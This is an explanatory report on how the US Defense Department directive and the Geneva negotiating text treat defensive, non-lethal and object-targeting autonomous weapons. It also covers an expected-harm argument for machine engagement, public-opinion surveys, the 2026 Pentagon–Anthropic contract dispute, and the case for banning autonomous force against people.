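# Defensive and non-lethal force by autonomous weapons when lethal decisions are reserved for humans

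## What current rules let a machine do without a human decision

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once it is activated. Warships have carried such guns for decades, because a missile skimming the sea leaves a crew only seconds to respond. The category has since grown to include drones and electronic weapons, and governments have argued for more than ten years, mostly in Geneva, about how to regulate it.

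A common position among officials and campaigners is that only a human should decide to kill, while machines may have more freedom to defend, to jam or disable equipment, or to use force that should leave people alive. Whether that division can hold depends first on the current rules. The two most important documents are a US Department of Defense directive, which governs American weapons in some detail, and a set of elements that states have negotiated in Geneva as a possible basis for an international agreement. Neither contains a flat rule that only a human may decide to kill. The directive sorts weapons mainly by their targets and by whether an operator supervises them. The December 2025 version of the Geneva text covers weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, whether or not anyone dies.

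### One ship and three weapons

As an example, a warship might have three weapons. A radar-guided gun shoots down incoming missiles. This is point defence, the close-range defence of a ship, vehicle or site against missiles, shells or aircraft. A jammer transmits radio energy to cut the link between a hostile drone and its pilot. A turret by the boarding ladder fires tear gas at people who try to climb aboard. The gun and the jammer resemble equipment in service today, but the turret is hypothetical.

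The gun uses kinetic force, which strikes with a projectile, blast or collision. The jammer uses non-kinetic force, which includes electronic attack. The turret is a non-lethal weapon, designed to disable people with a low risk of death or permanent injury. (Police forces usually prefer the term "less-lethal".) The gun and the jammer engage materiel targets, which are objects such as missiles, drones or vehicles, while the turret engages people. Some materiel targets have people inside, so the distinction would be less clear if the ship's gun fired at a helicopter instead of a missile.

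Each weapon can also run in more than one mode. In semi-autonomous mode, an operator selects the missile on a screen, and the gun then tracks it, times the shots and fires. In operator-supervised autonomous mode, the gun selects the missile itself while an operator watches and can stop the engagement. If the operator cannot stop the engagement, the gun is an unsupervised autonomous weapon system. The Pentagon also classifies the supervised gun as autonomous, because it selects the target and fires unless someone intervenes.

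These boundaries are less clear in practice. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a whole class of targets, such as every tank of a given model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* considers a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the individual tanks and still count as semi-autonomous. The same article describes the Altius drones of the American company Anduril, which can find and track targets and complete a whole mission by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision to engage. The same weapon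 can therefore fall into different legal categories depending on the procedure its users follow.

### Three ways to divide force

People who want machines to have some freedom can set the limit in at least three places, and the ship example shows that the choice matters.

A rule based on effect separates lethal from non-lethal force. It lets a machine use the jammer and the tear-gas turret without a human decision, but not the gun, whose shells can kill. A rule based on purpose separates defence from attack and allows all three, since each protects the ship. A rule based on target separates objects from people. It allows the gun and the jammer but not the turret, although the turret is much less likely than the gun to kill the person it hits.

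Effect, purpose and target are all hard to apply as tests in marginal cases. Effect depends on circumstances as well as design. A jammed drone may fall on a bystander, and tear gas is more dangerous in a closed compartment than on an open deck. Purpose depends partly on who is describing the situation, and a gun that protects a ship can also fire at an aircraft that had no intention of attacking it. Target is hard to apply when the object has a crew, though it otherwise seems the clearest of the three. Actual rules combine the three tests, with consequences that can't be predicted from the slogan that humans decide on life and death.

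### How the American directive sorts weapons

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually cite as Directive 3000.09. It replaced the original November 2012 version on 25 January 2023. It covers lethal and non-lethal force, both kinetic and non-kinetic, so it applies to all three of the ship's weapons. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed platforms.

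Every weapon in scope must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has not fixed what level is appropriate. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. The standard does not require a human to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a Washington think tank's analysis of the 2012 version of the policy, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy.

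Beyond that standard, an autonomous weapon system needs senior review unless an exemption applies. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development starts. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman and the under secretary for acquisition must then approve it before fielding. In the first review, the officials verify that the design and the plan for its use account for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also verify that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will end the engagement or seek further input from an operator. In the second, they verify that testing has covered realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions, and that a legal review is complete. If the military later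 changes the algorithms, targets or operating environment so substantially that the weapon no longer matches what the officials approved, it must go through both reviews again.

Paragraph 1.2.d of the directive removes four kinds of weapon from this process:

- Paragraph 1.2.d(1) exempts semi-autonomous weapon systems, whatever force they use, provided that they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
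- Paragraph 1.2.d(2) exempts operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems that engage materiel targets in local defence, to intercept attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. The weapon must protect an installation with personnel or a platform with people on board.
- Paragraph 1.2.d(3) exempts operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems that engage materiel targets in order to defend deployed vehicles or vessels without a crew.
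- Paragraph 1.2.d(4) exempts autonomous weapon systems that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets, in line with the Pentagon's separate policy on non-lethal weapons.

Figure 1 of the directive presents these paragraphs as a flow chart. The first question is whether an earlier senior approval already covers the weapon or whether its only intended use is semi-autonomous. The next three questions each cover one of the remaining exemptions. If any answer is yes, the weapon follows the ordinary acquisition process. If every answer is no, it goes to the senior officials, and if they refuse approval, the department may neither develop nor field it.

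### The ship's weapons in the flow chart

In its supervised autonomous mode, the gun picks its own targets, so it is not purely semi-autonomous. Even if no earlier approval covers it, the gun is exempt because the answer to the second question is yes: it engages only missiles, it protects a ship with people on board, the attacks are time-critical, and an operator can stop it.

The jammer passes even more easily. It too can qualify as supervised defence of a crewed ship if an operator is watching. Without an operator, it still passes on the last question, because it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against drones.

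If the tear-gas turret chooses for itself whom to gas, it is an autonomous weapon system. It qualifies for none of the three exemptions for such systems, because each covers only materiel targets, not people. It therefore needs two rounds of senior review, as a machine-gun turret in the same place would, even though the gas is not expected to kill, the turret defends the ship, and an operator is ready to stop it.

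Small changes to the three weapons show which conditions do the work.

| Change to the ship's weapons | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The crew can no longer stop the gun once it is active | Senior review | Paragraphs (2) and (3) both require an operator who can intervene |
| The supervised gun moves to an escort vessel with no crew | Exempt | Paragraph (3) covers the defence of uncrewed vessels |
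| The gun, still choosing its own targets, joins an attack on vehicles ashore | Senior review | The vehicles are materiel, but this is not defence |
| The jammer runs with nobody watching | Exempt | Paragraph (4) has no requirement of supervision |
| The jammer supports an attack on an enemy's radio links | Exempt | Paragraph (4) has no requirement of defence |
| An operator selects each person before the turret fires | Exempt | The turret is now semi-autonomous under paragraph (1), if it has no autonomous mode |

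All three distinctions discussed earlier appear in these exemptions, but not equally. Target always matters, because an autonomous weapon system is exempt from senior review only if it engages materiel. Purpose matters for the gun, in combination with supervision. Effect matters only in paragraph (4), and non-lethality is not enough even there, because the weapon must also be non-kinetic. A device that fired a net at a drone would strike it physically, so it would not qualify under that paragraph, however harmless the net. It would need a supervising operator and a defensive role to be exempt under another paragraph.

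The exemption for the gun could also allow it to kill people. Paragraph (2) covers materiel targets and does not require that they be unoccupied. The directive leaves "materiel" to be defined by the Pentagon's general military dictionary. On the ordinary reading, an attacking aircraft with a pilot is a materiel target, so a supervised gun could select it, shoot it down and kill the pilot without senior review of the weapon. A rule that reserved lethal decisions for humans would have to treat that case differently.

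The turret's exemption under paragraph (1) could also be stretched. If an operator may select a "specific target group", the operator might designate the whole boarding party and let the turret decide whom to gas and in what order. The directive's examples of such groups are aircraft, tanks and ships, and none involve people. It is unclear whether a crowd could count as one discrete group, and Just Security has urged the Pentagon to clarify how tightly bounded a group must be.

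### What an exemption leaves in place

A weapon exempt from senior review must still meet most other requirements. Under the directive, Pentagon acquisition rules must make programme offices document, before formal development and again before fielding, that they have found the weapon to fall within one of the four paragraphs. Its hardware and software still go through verification and realistic testing against opponents who adapt, and the military must test again after later changes to make sure that critical safety features still work. Operators need training and a clear way to switch the weapon's functions on and off. Lawyers must review the weapon, and the people who use it must follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. The law of war may restrict the tear-gas turret more than senior review would, because the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids riot-control agents as a method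 of warfare.

Testing aims to limit what the Pentagon calls unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to target. The directive sets no numerical limit on them. It defines the goal as reducing their probability and consequences to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, and it expressly states that the goal is not the lowest possible risk. The same standard applies to exempt and non-exempt weapons, but different officials judge whether a weapon meets it. The military services and ordinary acquisition officials judge exempt weapons, while three of the department's most senior officials judge non-exempt ones.

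The exemptions depend on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon, and a commander needs senior approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way the four paragraphs do not cover. Under this rule, the crew could not set the supervised gun to attack swimmers without that approval. It is unclear whether anyone outside the chain of command would notice a violation, and the published directive does not provide for public reporting of the exemptions.

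The directive also does not prohibit any class of weapon. Breaking Defense quoted an explanation at the 2023 release that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". A fully autonomous weapon that hunted people could go ahead if the senior officials approved it, and the deputy secretary of defense may waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not show whether anyone has sought or obtained approval for such a weapon. Just Security's reading, that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon, therefore goes further than the text supports. The article acknowledges that the Pentagon has not directly stated that it is not deploying them.

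### The update that President Trump ordered

These rules may change soon. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), published as the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). Section 3(a) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. The Pentagon took more than ten years to replace the 2012 version, so an annual review could change the exemptions much more often.

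The memorandum gives no instructions about the exemptions, lethality or the distinction between people and materiel. It requires the update to fit the policy in its second section, which calls for faster adoption of AI and for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". That policy also requires that AI systems be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and commanders remain accountable for how they use them. Officials could therefore find support in the memorandum for removing senior review as an unnecessary barrier or for keeping it.

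Political pressure favoured loosening the rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, and that in February and March the Pentagon took coercive steps against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite, asking how the department would mitigate them if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over force.

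No updated directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. 谭 (2026) reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a dispatch from the Chinese news agency Xinhua relaying Washington Post reporting, that the revision was under way and that the government had released no new version by late September. News coverage since then has not turned one up. The Pentagon could have issued guidance without publishing it, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex, but on the public record the four exemptions of 2023 still stand.

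### The Geneva text and the word "lethal"

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons which cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems and asked it to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding. The group worked by consensus from a "rolling text" that its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised during the talks. According to Varella (2025), who covered the September 2025 session for a disarmament group in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the chair proposed a new version of the text's opening part, and the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed its own wording.

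The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) was the most settled of that year, though the group called its agreement provisional and stated that there was no consensus on any part until there was consensus on the whole. The text characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons combined with other technology that together can find, choose and attack a target while no human operator steps in to carry out any of those stages. A system still qualifies if a human operator set the parameters of its targets, or if it "can be used in a way that does not result in loss of life", for instance to destroy objects or cause injury. States may later modify the characterisation or exclude certain types of system.

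The definition does not require a system to be lethal, although the word "lethal" is in the name. The ship's gun meets the definition when it selects which missiles to shoot at by itself, even if it never hits a person. On a literal reading, so does the tear-gas turret, since it is a weapon that identifies, selects and engages people by itself. The jammer is less certain, because the text does not define "weapon" and some states may regard electronic interference as something else.

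The loss-of-life clause is also ambiguous. It concerns a lethal autonomous weapon system that *can* be used without killing, which most naturally describes a deadly weapon used with restraint. A government that wanted to keep its automated tear gas outside the rules could argue that a device built never to kill is different and that the word "lethal" must mean something. The characterisation gives that argument little support, because it does not require a weapon to be deadly. Still, the clause would have settled the point if it had referred to systems designed for non-lethal effect.

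The December text differs more sharply from the American directive in its treatment of defence, because it has no exemption for point defence, supervised weapons or materiel targets. Every system inside the characterisation is subject to the same requirement of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The accompanying measures are mostly recommendations, worded with "should". They call for limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a system can undertake alone, ensuring that someone can deactivate it in time, and preventing it from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. One recommendation is to restrict the use of these systems to "military objects". Read literally, that would bring the text close to a rule that separates objects from people as targets, but its stated aim is to protect civilians,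 and the group did not specify whether the systems could target soldiers.

The outright prohibitions bar states only from using systems that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, or that cannot otherwise comply with international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs armed conflict. Existing law already forbids most of this for any weapon. A wide definition constrains a government less when the duties attached to it are modest, which may help explain how states that disagree about regulation could accept a definition that includes non-lethal use.

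### The report of September 2026 and the November conference

The group finished its work on the night of Friday 4 September 2026. According to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026), the convention's 128 parties agreed on the basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons and their use. The chair outlined the group's report to a preparatory committee the following week, as transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The report contains a characterisation of these weapons, an affirmation that humanitarian law applies to them, related prohibitions, and a requirement of human judgement and control. It also contains measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life and provisions on responsibility. The group recommended that the November review conference endorse the elements and decide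 by consensus how the work should continue.

Changes in the last hours of negotiation weakened the text. Citing documents it had seen and three people with knowledge of the talks, the Washington Post reported, as 谭 relays, that American and Russian diplomats pressed on the final day to remove several safeguards. These included requirements that systems behave "predictably" and "reliably", that users take ethical considerations into account, and that a human review the targets an AI system had identified before a strike. The December text had called for "due regard for ethical considerations", so at least one of the deletions removed language the group had already provisionally agreed on. Each of the two delegations brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Austria's delegate told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had made partly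 fundamental changes at the last minute and that the outcome was well below Austria's expectations.

Whether the clause on loss of life was kept is unconfirmed. The journalist Olivia Le Poidevin reported from the final session that delegations still disagreed over words such as "lethality" and over the section on human judgement and control. The chair told the preparatory committee that the characterisation should "withstand the test of time", but did not quote its wording. If the clause was removed, the case for excluding tear gas and jammers from the Geneva rules became stronger, because nothing would then qualify the word "lethal" in the name.

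States came to the November conference with different aims. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that another round of discussion would resolve nothing. Russia told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

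Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament listed the conference for 16 to 20 November. The conference was to determine the next steps, and 谭 reported that its agenda included whether to work towards a legally binding treaty. States could still change the meaning of "lethal" after endorsing the elements. The group had recommended endorsement "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and the December text already allowed states to modify the characterisation or exclude types of system later. States can therefore reopen the question of whether a machine that gasses people without killing them counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system.

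## The case for letting machines defend and use non-lethal force

People who defend the American exemptions for point defence and jamming usually give their reasons piecemeal. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering and one of the officials who conduct senior reviews, has stated some of them bluntly.

SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that on a podcast in early March 2026, Michael asked listeners to imagine that the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said a human operator might not be able to make out the target by eye, and that an autonomous interception would carry little risk because it would happen in space and "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". He also asked who could oppose a laser that shot down drones by itself over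 a base full of sleeping soldiers.

### The steps of the argument

The first argument is speed. A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying 5 metres above the waves from about 28 kilometres away. The missile then arrives in roughly 90 seconds at 300 metres per second, or about 30 seconds at 900. One alert officer can approve one shot in 90 seconds, but if twenty missiles arrive together, the officer has less than five seconds for each. Breaking Defense explains that the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air-defence systems often have a mode for such attacks in which the operator lets the computer choose targets and fire. The 2023 revision of the directive extended the point-defence exemption to networked defences whose operator is somewhere else, so the weapon may still fire if the link to that operator fails. This could save a base whose attacker jams its communications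 first, but it could also kill people if the system makes a mistake, as Patriot launchers did in 2003.

A common moral objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine doesn't understand what it means to kill someone, and that its victim cannot appeal to its humanity. A missile has no life to lose, so the objection doesn't apply to shooting one down. The people the missile would have hit, possibly hundreds of them, do have a claim to protection.

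Some mistakes are also easier to reverse than others. An operator who learns that a jammed drone belonged to a television crew can switch the jammer off, and the crew can often fly the drone again. Most people recover from tear gas, but the deaths caused by a shell that hits an airliner are permanent. If a machine's mistakes can mostly be reversed but the harm from a missed attack cannot, then a rule that makes the machine wait for a human will lead to deaths.

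The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots can show more restraint than soldiers. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot to survive, but a robot has no life to protect, so it can wait until it is more certain. *Algorithmic Aversion*, a study of American attitudes to autonomous drones, lists this, along with better sensors and freedom from emotion, among the reasons such weapons might one day distinguish combatants from civilians better than soldiers do. Arkin's argument also applies to non-lethal force. A robot guarding a gate could try a warning and then a non-lethal weapon when a frightened guard would already have fired a rifle.

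American policy accepts only part of this argument, since the robot at the gate would need senior review if it chose its own targets, even if its weapon were mild. Arkin's reasoning also gives little support to the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, because a machine that shoots to save itself loses the advantage he describes. The exemption makes more sense if people depend on the vehicle, for example to carry their ammunition.

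### The inequality

The argument amounts to a comparison of expected harms. Let p be the probability that the target is hostile. A defender should engage when

p × (harm prevented) > (1 − p) × (harm of a wrong engagement)

The harm prevented is the harm that a hostile target would do if left alone, minus any that it still does after the engagement, for example through falling debris. If B is the harm prevented and C is the harm of a wrong engagement, the condition becomes p > C / (B + C), so the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If they are equal, the defender should engage when p is above 50 per cent. If failing to stop an attack is 200 times worse than a wrong engagement, the threshold falls to about half of one per cent.

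An example with invented numbers shows how much the setting matters. Suppose a missile that gets through kills 20 sailors on average. Very little except a missile flies at 300 metres per second just above the open sea, so p might be 0.95. When the radar is wrong, the gun usually fires at nothing, but one mistake in twenty hits an aircraft and kills the two people aboard. A wrong engagement therefore causes an average of 0.1 deaths.

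The example of the unknown drone over a city needs an extra step, because even a good detector can leave a low probability, p, that a flagged drone is hostile. Suppose one drone in a thousand is hostile, and software flags 95 per cent of hostile drones and 5 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 drones, it flags 95 hostile ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so a flagged drone has about a 2 per cent chance of being hostile. Suppose also that a hostile drone would kill two people, that shooting at a harmless drone kills someone one time in ten through stray rounds and wreckage, and that jamming a harmless drone kills someone one time in 200.

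| Situation | p | Harm prevented (deaths) | Harm of a wrong engagement (deaths) | Two sides of the inequality | Engage if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile over open sea, gun | 0.95 | 20 | 0.1 | 19 against 0.005 | 0.5% |
| The same, if every mistake hit an airliner carrying 150 | 0.95 | 20 | 150 | 19 against 7.5 | 88% |
| Unknown drone over a city, gun | 0.02 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.04 against 0.098 | 4.8% |
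| Unknown drone over a city, jammer | 0.02 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.04 against 0.0049 | 0.25% |

Over open sea, the defender should fire under any plausible adjustment to the numbers. Near an air route, the defender should still fire at 95 per cent but not at 85. Over the city, the defender should use the jammer but not the gun, although the jammer will hit about 49 harmless drones for each hostile one. The conclusion about the jammer is sensitive to the assumed death rate, and would reverse if jamming killed someone once in 20 mistakes instead of once in 200.

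### When the machine should decide alone

The inequality shows when to engage but not who should decide, since an operator could apply the same rule. To justify leaving the operator out, a defender must also show that consulting the operator would do more harm than it prevents.

Let d be the share of successful interceptions that the defence would lose by asking, either because the operator answers too late or because the operator wrongly refuses. Let r be the share of wrong engagements that the operator would catch. The machine should act alone when

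p × d × (harm prevented) > (1 − p) × r × (harm of a wrong engagement)

On the ship, suppose that asking the operator first would lose one interception in ten and that the operator would catch half the mistakes. Asking would then cause 1.9 expected deaths and prevent 0.0025, so the gun should not wait. Over the city, suppose the drone is slow enough that asking would lose only 2 per cent of interceptions, and that an operator looking through a camera would recognise 90 per cent of the harmless drones. Asking would then cause 0.0008 expected deaths and prevent 0.0044, so the operator should decide, even though the weapon is only a jammer. If asking would lose more than about 11 per cent of interceptions, as it might if a swarm arrived, the jammer should not wait.

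A weapon's mildness can therefore justify using it on weak evidence, but not using it without a human. Only a need for speed or a shortage of operators could justify that, and the formula leaves out the shortage. This poses a problem for the fourth American exemption, which lets a jammer run unsupervised even when speed isn't needed.

Most of the premises are matters of fact, such as the warning time, the number of simultaneous attacks, the share of approaching objects that are hostile, the error rates of the machine and its operators, the number of people a missed attack would kill, and how often the victims of a mistake recover. Tests and accident records can narrow these down, though an enemy can change several of them by flying something that looks civilian. Whether an object has people in it or under it is also a matter of fact, but the defender sometimes doesn't know the answer.

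Few people dispute the moral premise that an object has no claim to life, but adding up deaths is more contentious. The inequality gives equal weight to a sailor killed by a missile and a passenger killed by the ship's own gun, while many people think killing a bystander is worse than failing to prevent a death. If deaths caused by the defender count ten times as much, the ship should still fire, but the city jammer should not be used. The law of war also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, so a captain could not open fire on a 1 per cent suspicion just because the expected deaths favoured it.

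### Whether protection wins public support

Public opinion matters because campaigners cite it as evidence that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience, a standard in the law of war. The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013 and found that about 55 per cent opposed the weapons. Michael Horowitz, who later presented the 2023 directive to reporters as a Pentagon official, tested whether that opposition depended on circumstances. He asked one group a plain version of the question, told some others that the weapons would protect US troops, and told others that the weapons were, or were not, more effective than the alternatives.

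In the group given no extra information, 48 per cent opposed the weapons and 38 per cent supported them. Support rose when the weapons appeared more necessary. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, concluded that opposition is "contextual" and that it was too early to claim that the weapons violate the public conscience. Carpenter replied that the added information covered only possible benefits, and Horowitz conceded that he had included no condition in which the weapons performed worse. The experiment also used a convenience sample. Its results support the view that protecting soldiers makes autonomous weapons more acceptable, but they can't show how much of that support would remain after news of an accident.

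*Algorithmic Aversion* describes a June 2022 experiment on the risk of mistakes. Researchers gave 999 American adults a scenario in which a United Nations force in Nigeria had found a suspected insurgent camp in a village. The commander could send a drone whose pilot chose the target or one that chose its own target. Each participant read one of five versions, which differed in the stated risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents and in whether officers would be held accountable.

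With no information about risk, only 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone. Telling people that the two drones were equally error-prone doubled the odds that they would choose the autonomous one, and telling them that it made slightly fewer mistakes multiplied the odds by another ten. Neither a larger advantage nor a promise that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths had a significant further effect. The starting figure may have been so low because people assumed the autonomous drone would make more mistakes. In a separate sample of 300 people, the average guess for the risk of misidentification was 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one.

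This fits the expected-harm argument well, since people became much more willing to use the machine once they believed it made fewer mistakes. But the experiment did not test defence, because the scenario was an attack on people and both drones kept the troops out of danger. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed* that how stable such attitudes are depends partly on whether they rest on moral conviction or on concern about outcomes. Someone who objects on principle to machines killing people has less reason to change their mind when the error rate falls.

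The most recent evidence is a survey by Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), *Beyond Killer Robots*, which asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Americans gave an average of 4.99 to AI-controlled drones that disrupt enemy communications and 4.31 to an AI-controlled "defense system" that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The British averages were 4.71 and 3.89. The defence system had the lowest average of the six uses in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain.

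The word "defense" evidently didn't reassure people much, but the question didn't mention anyone the system would protect, and "enemy units" suggests soldiers more than missiles. The survey supports a looser rule for jamming more clearly than one for defense, and it doesn't show how people would rate a gun that shot only at missiles.

### Missile defence in the Anthropic dispute

Defensive autonomy became a contract issue in February 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over fully autonomous weapons. Both sides accepted that AI might help to stop missiles, but they disagreed about whether Anthropic's contract could list such uses as exceptions.

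The facts of the dispute are largely uncontested. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for military users had always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

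The two sides disagree about what happened when Michael raised missile defence in early December. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spokesman called a similar account, from people familiar with the administration, "patently false" and said that every draft contract the company proposed would have allowed missile defence and similar uses. At a meeting with Hegseth on 24 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated that Claude could be used to automate missile defence.

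The difference matters because a phone call in the middle of a 90-second attack would defeat the purpose. Michael's own podcast account partly supports Anthropic's version. He said the company offered one exception when he raised the hypersonic missile and another when he raised a drone swarm. Those offers fit a clause written into the contract in advance better than a request for permission during an attack, though they don't rule out such a request. The district court found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

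Amodei (2026) did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, he wrote on 26 February that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He defined such weapons as ones that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. The definition doesn't distinguish missiles from people, so an interceptor that ran without a human would meet it, which helps explain why missile defence needed an exception. In terms of the inequality, Amodei was disputing the error rates of frontier AI systems, which differ from those of guns that rely on simpler radar rules.

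The Pentagon's public case was mostly about authority. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions (Fortune, 2026). A senior official told Albergotti that the dispute had nothing to do with the use of autonomous weapons and said, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

On 27 February Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive defence contracts. A California court ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In October former US officials urged the appeals court to reconsider.

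Michael refused the exceptions because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. That objection is reasonable for a contract with a private supplier, which the department cannot rewrite alone. But the Pentagon governs its own weapons in much the same way, with four exempt classes listed in advance. The laser protecting sleeping soldiers fits one of those classes if an operator stays awake to stop it. The hypersonic interceptor in space fits less clearly, because the exemption covers only local defence, so it might have to go to senior review, where Michael would have a vote.

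## The case for drawing the line at people instead of at death

Comparing expected harms means treating a person on the ship's boarding ladder much like an incoming missile. Each has some probability of being hostile, and a mistake about either does harm. Many opponents of autonomous weapons reject this approach and hold that no machine should choose a person as a target, whatever the weapon, though a machine may choose objects within limits. Under that rule, a human would have to choose each person the ship's tear-gas turret fired at.

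### Who holds this view

On 12 May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, asked states to prohibit autonomous weapon systems "designed or used to apply force against persons". This wording covers any kind of force, including tear gas as well as bullets. The ICRC also called for a ban on systems whose effects users cannot predict, and for limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of the rest. Its legal paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), first published in October 2025, repeats the recommendation but leaves ethics and policing outside its scope.

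Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, proposes one ban on systems that target people and another on systems that work without meaningful human control. Such control requires that operators understand the system, can intervene, and limit where and how long it runs. Both bans would apply to police as well as armies. The American directive governs only the Department of Defense, so it would not restrict a police department or border agency that bought the turret.

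Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was the UN's expert on unlawful killings from 2010 to 2016, shared most of the reasoning behind the ICRC's rule but drew the line elsewhere. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he accepted some autonomy in force against people as long as humans kept meaningful control, but rejected full autonomy even if it saved lives.

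### What a sensor can know about a person

An autonomous weapon matches what its sensors detect against a target profile, such as a shape, a heat signature or a speed. The ICRC argues that no profile can settle whether a person is a lawful target, because the answer depends on context and can change within seconds. To a sensor, a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises his hands may look like one who is about to shoulder it. A wounded soldier may move towards the enemy line to get medical help. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. A civilian who steals weapons from a base may be a lawful target if he is helping the enemy but not if he wants them for himself.

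A tank's status is much more stable than a person's. It is a military objective by nature, and its profile is unlikely to match anything civilian. A truck that soldiers have requisitioned is harder to classify, because another truck of the same model may be carrying refugees. The ICRC would therefore let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, which excludes requisitioned trucks and hotels as well as people.

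This argument is mostly about mistakes, so better sensors and software could weaken it. Some supporters of a ban see that as a reason not to rely on it. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* objects that an argument built on protecting civilians is open to "technological fixes" and implies that machines may attack combatants if civilians stay unharmed. It recommends arguing instead that only humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. Many people find that principle compelling, but it reserves only killing for humans, so it doesn't restrict the turret.

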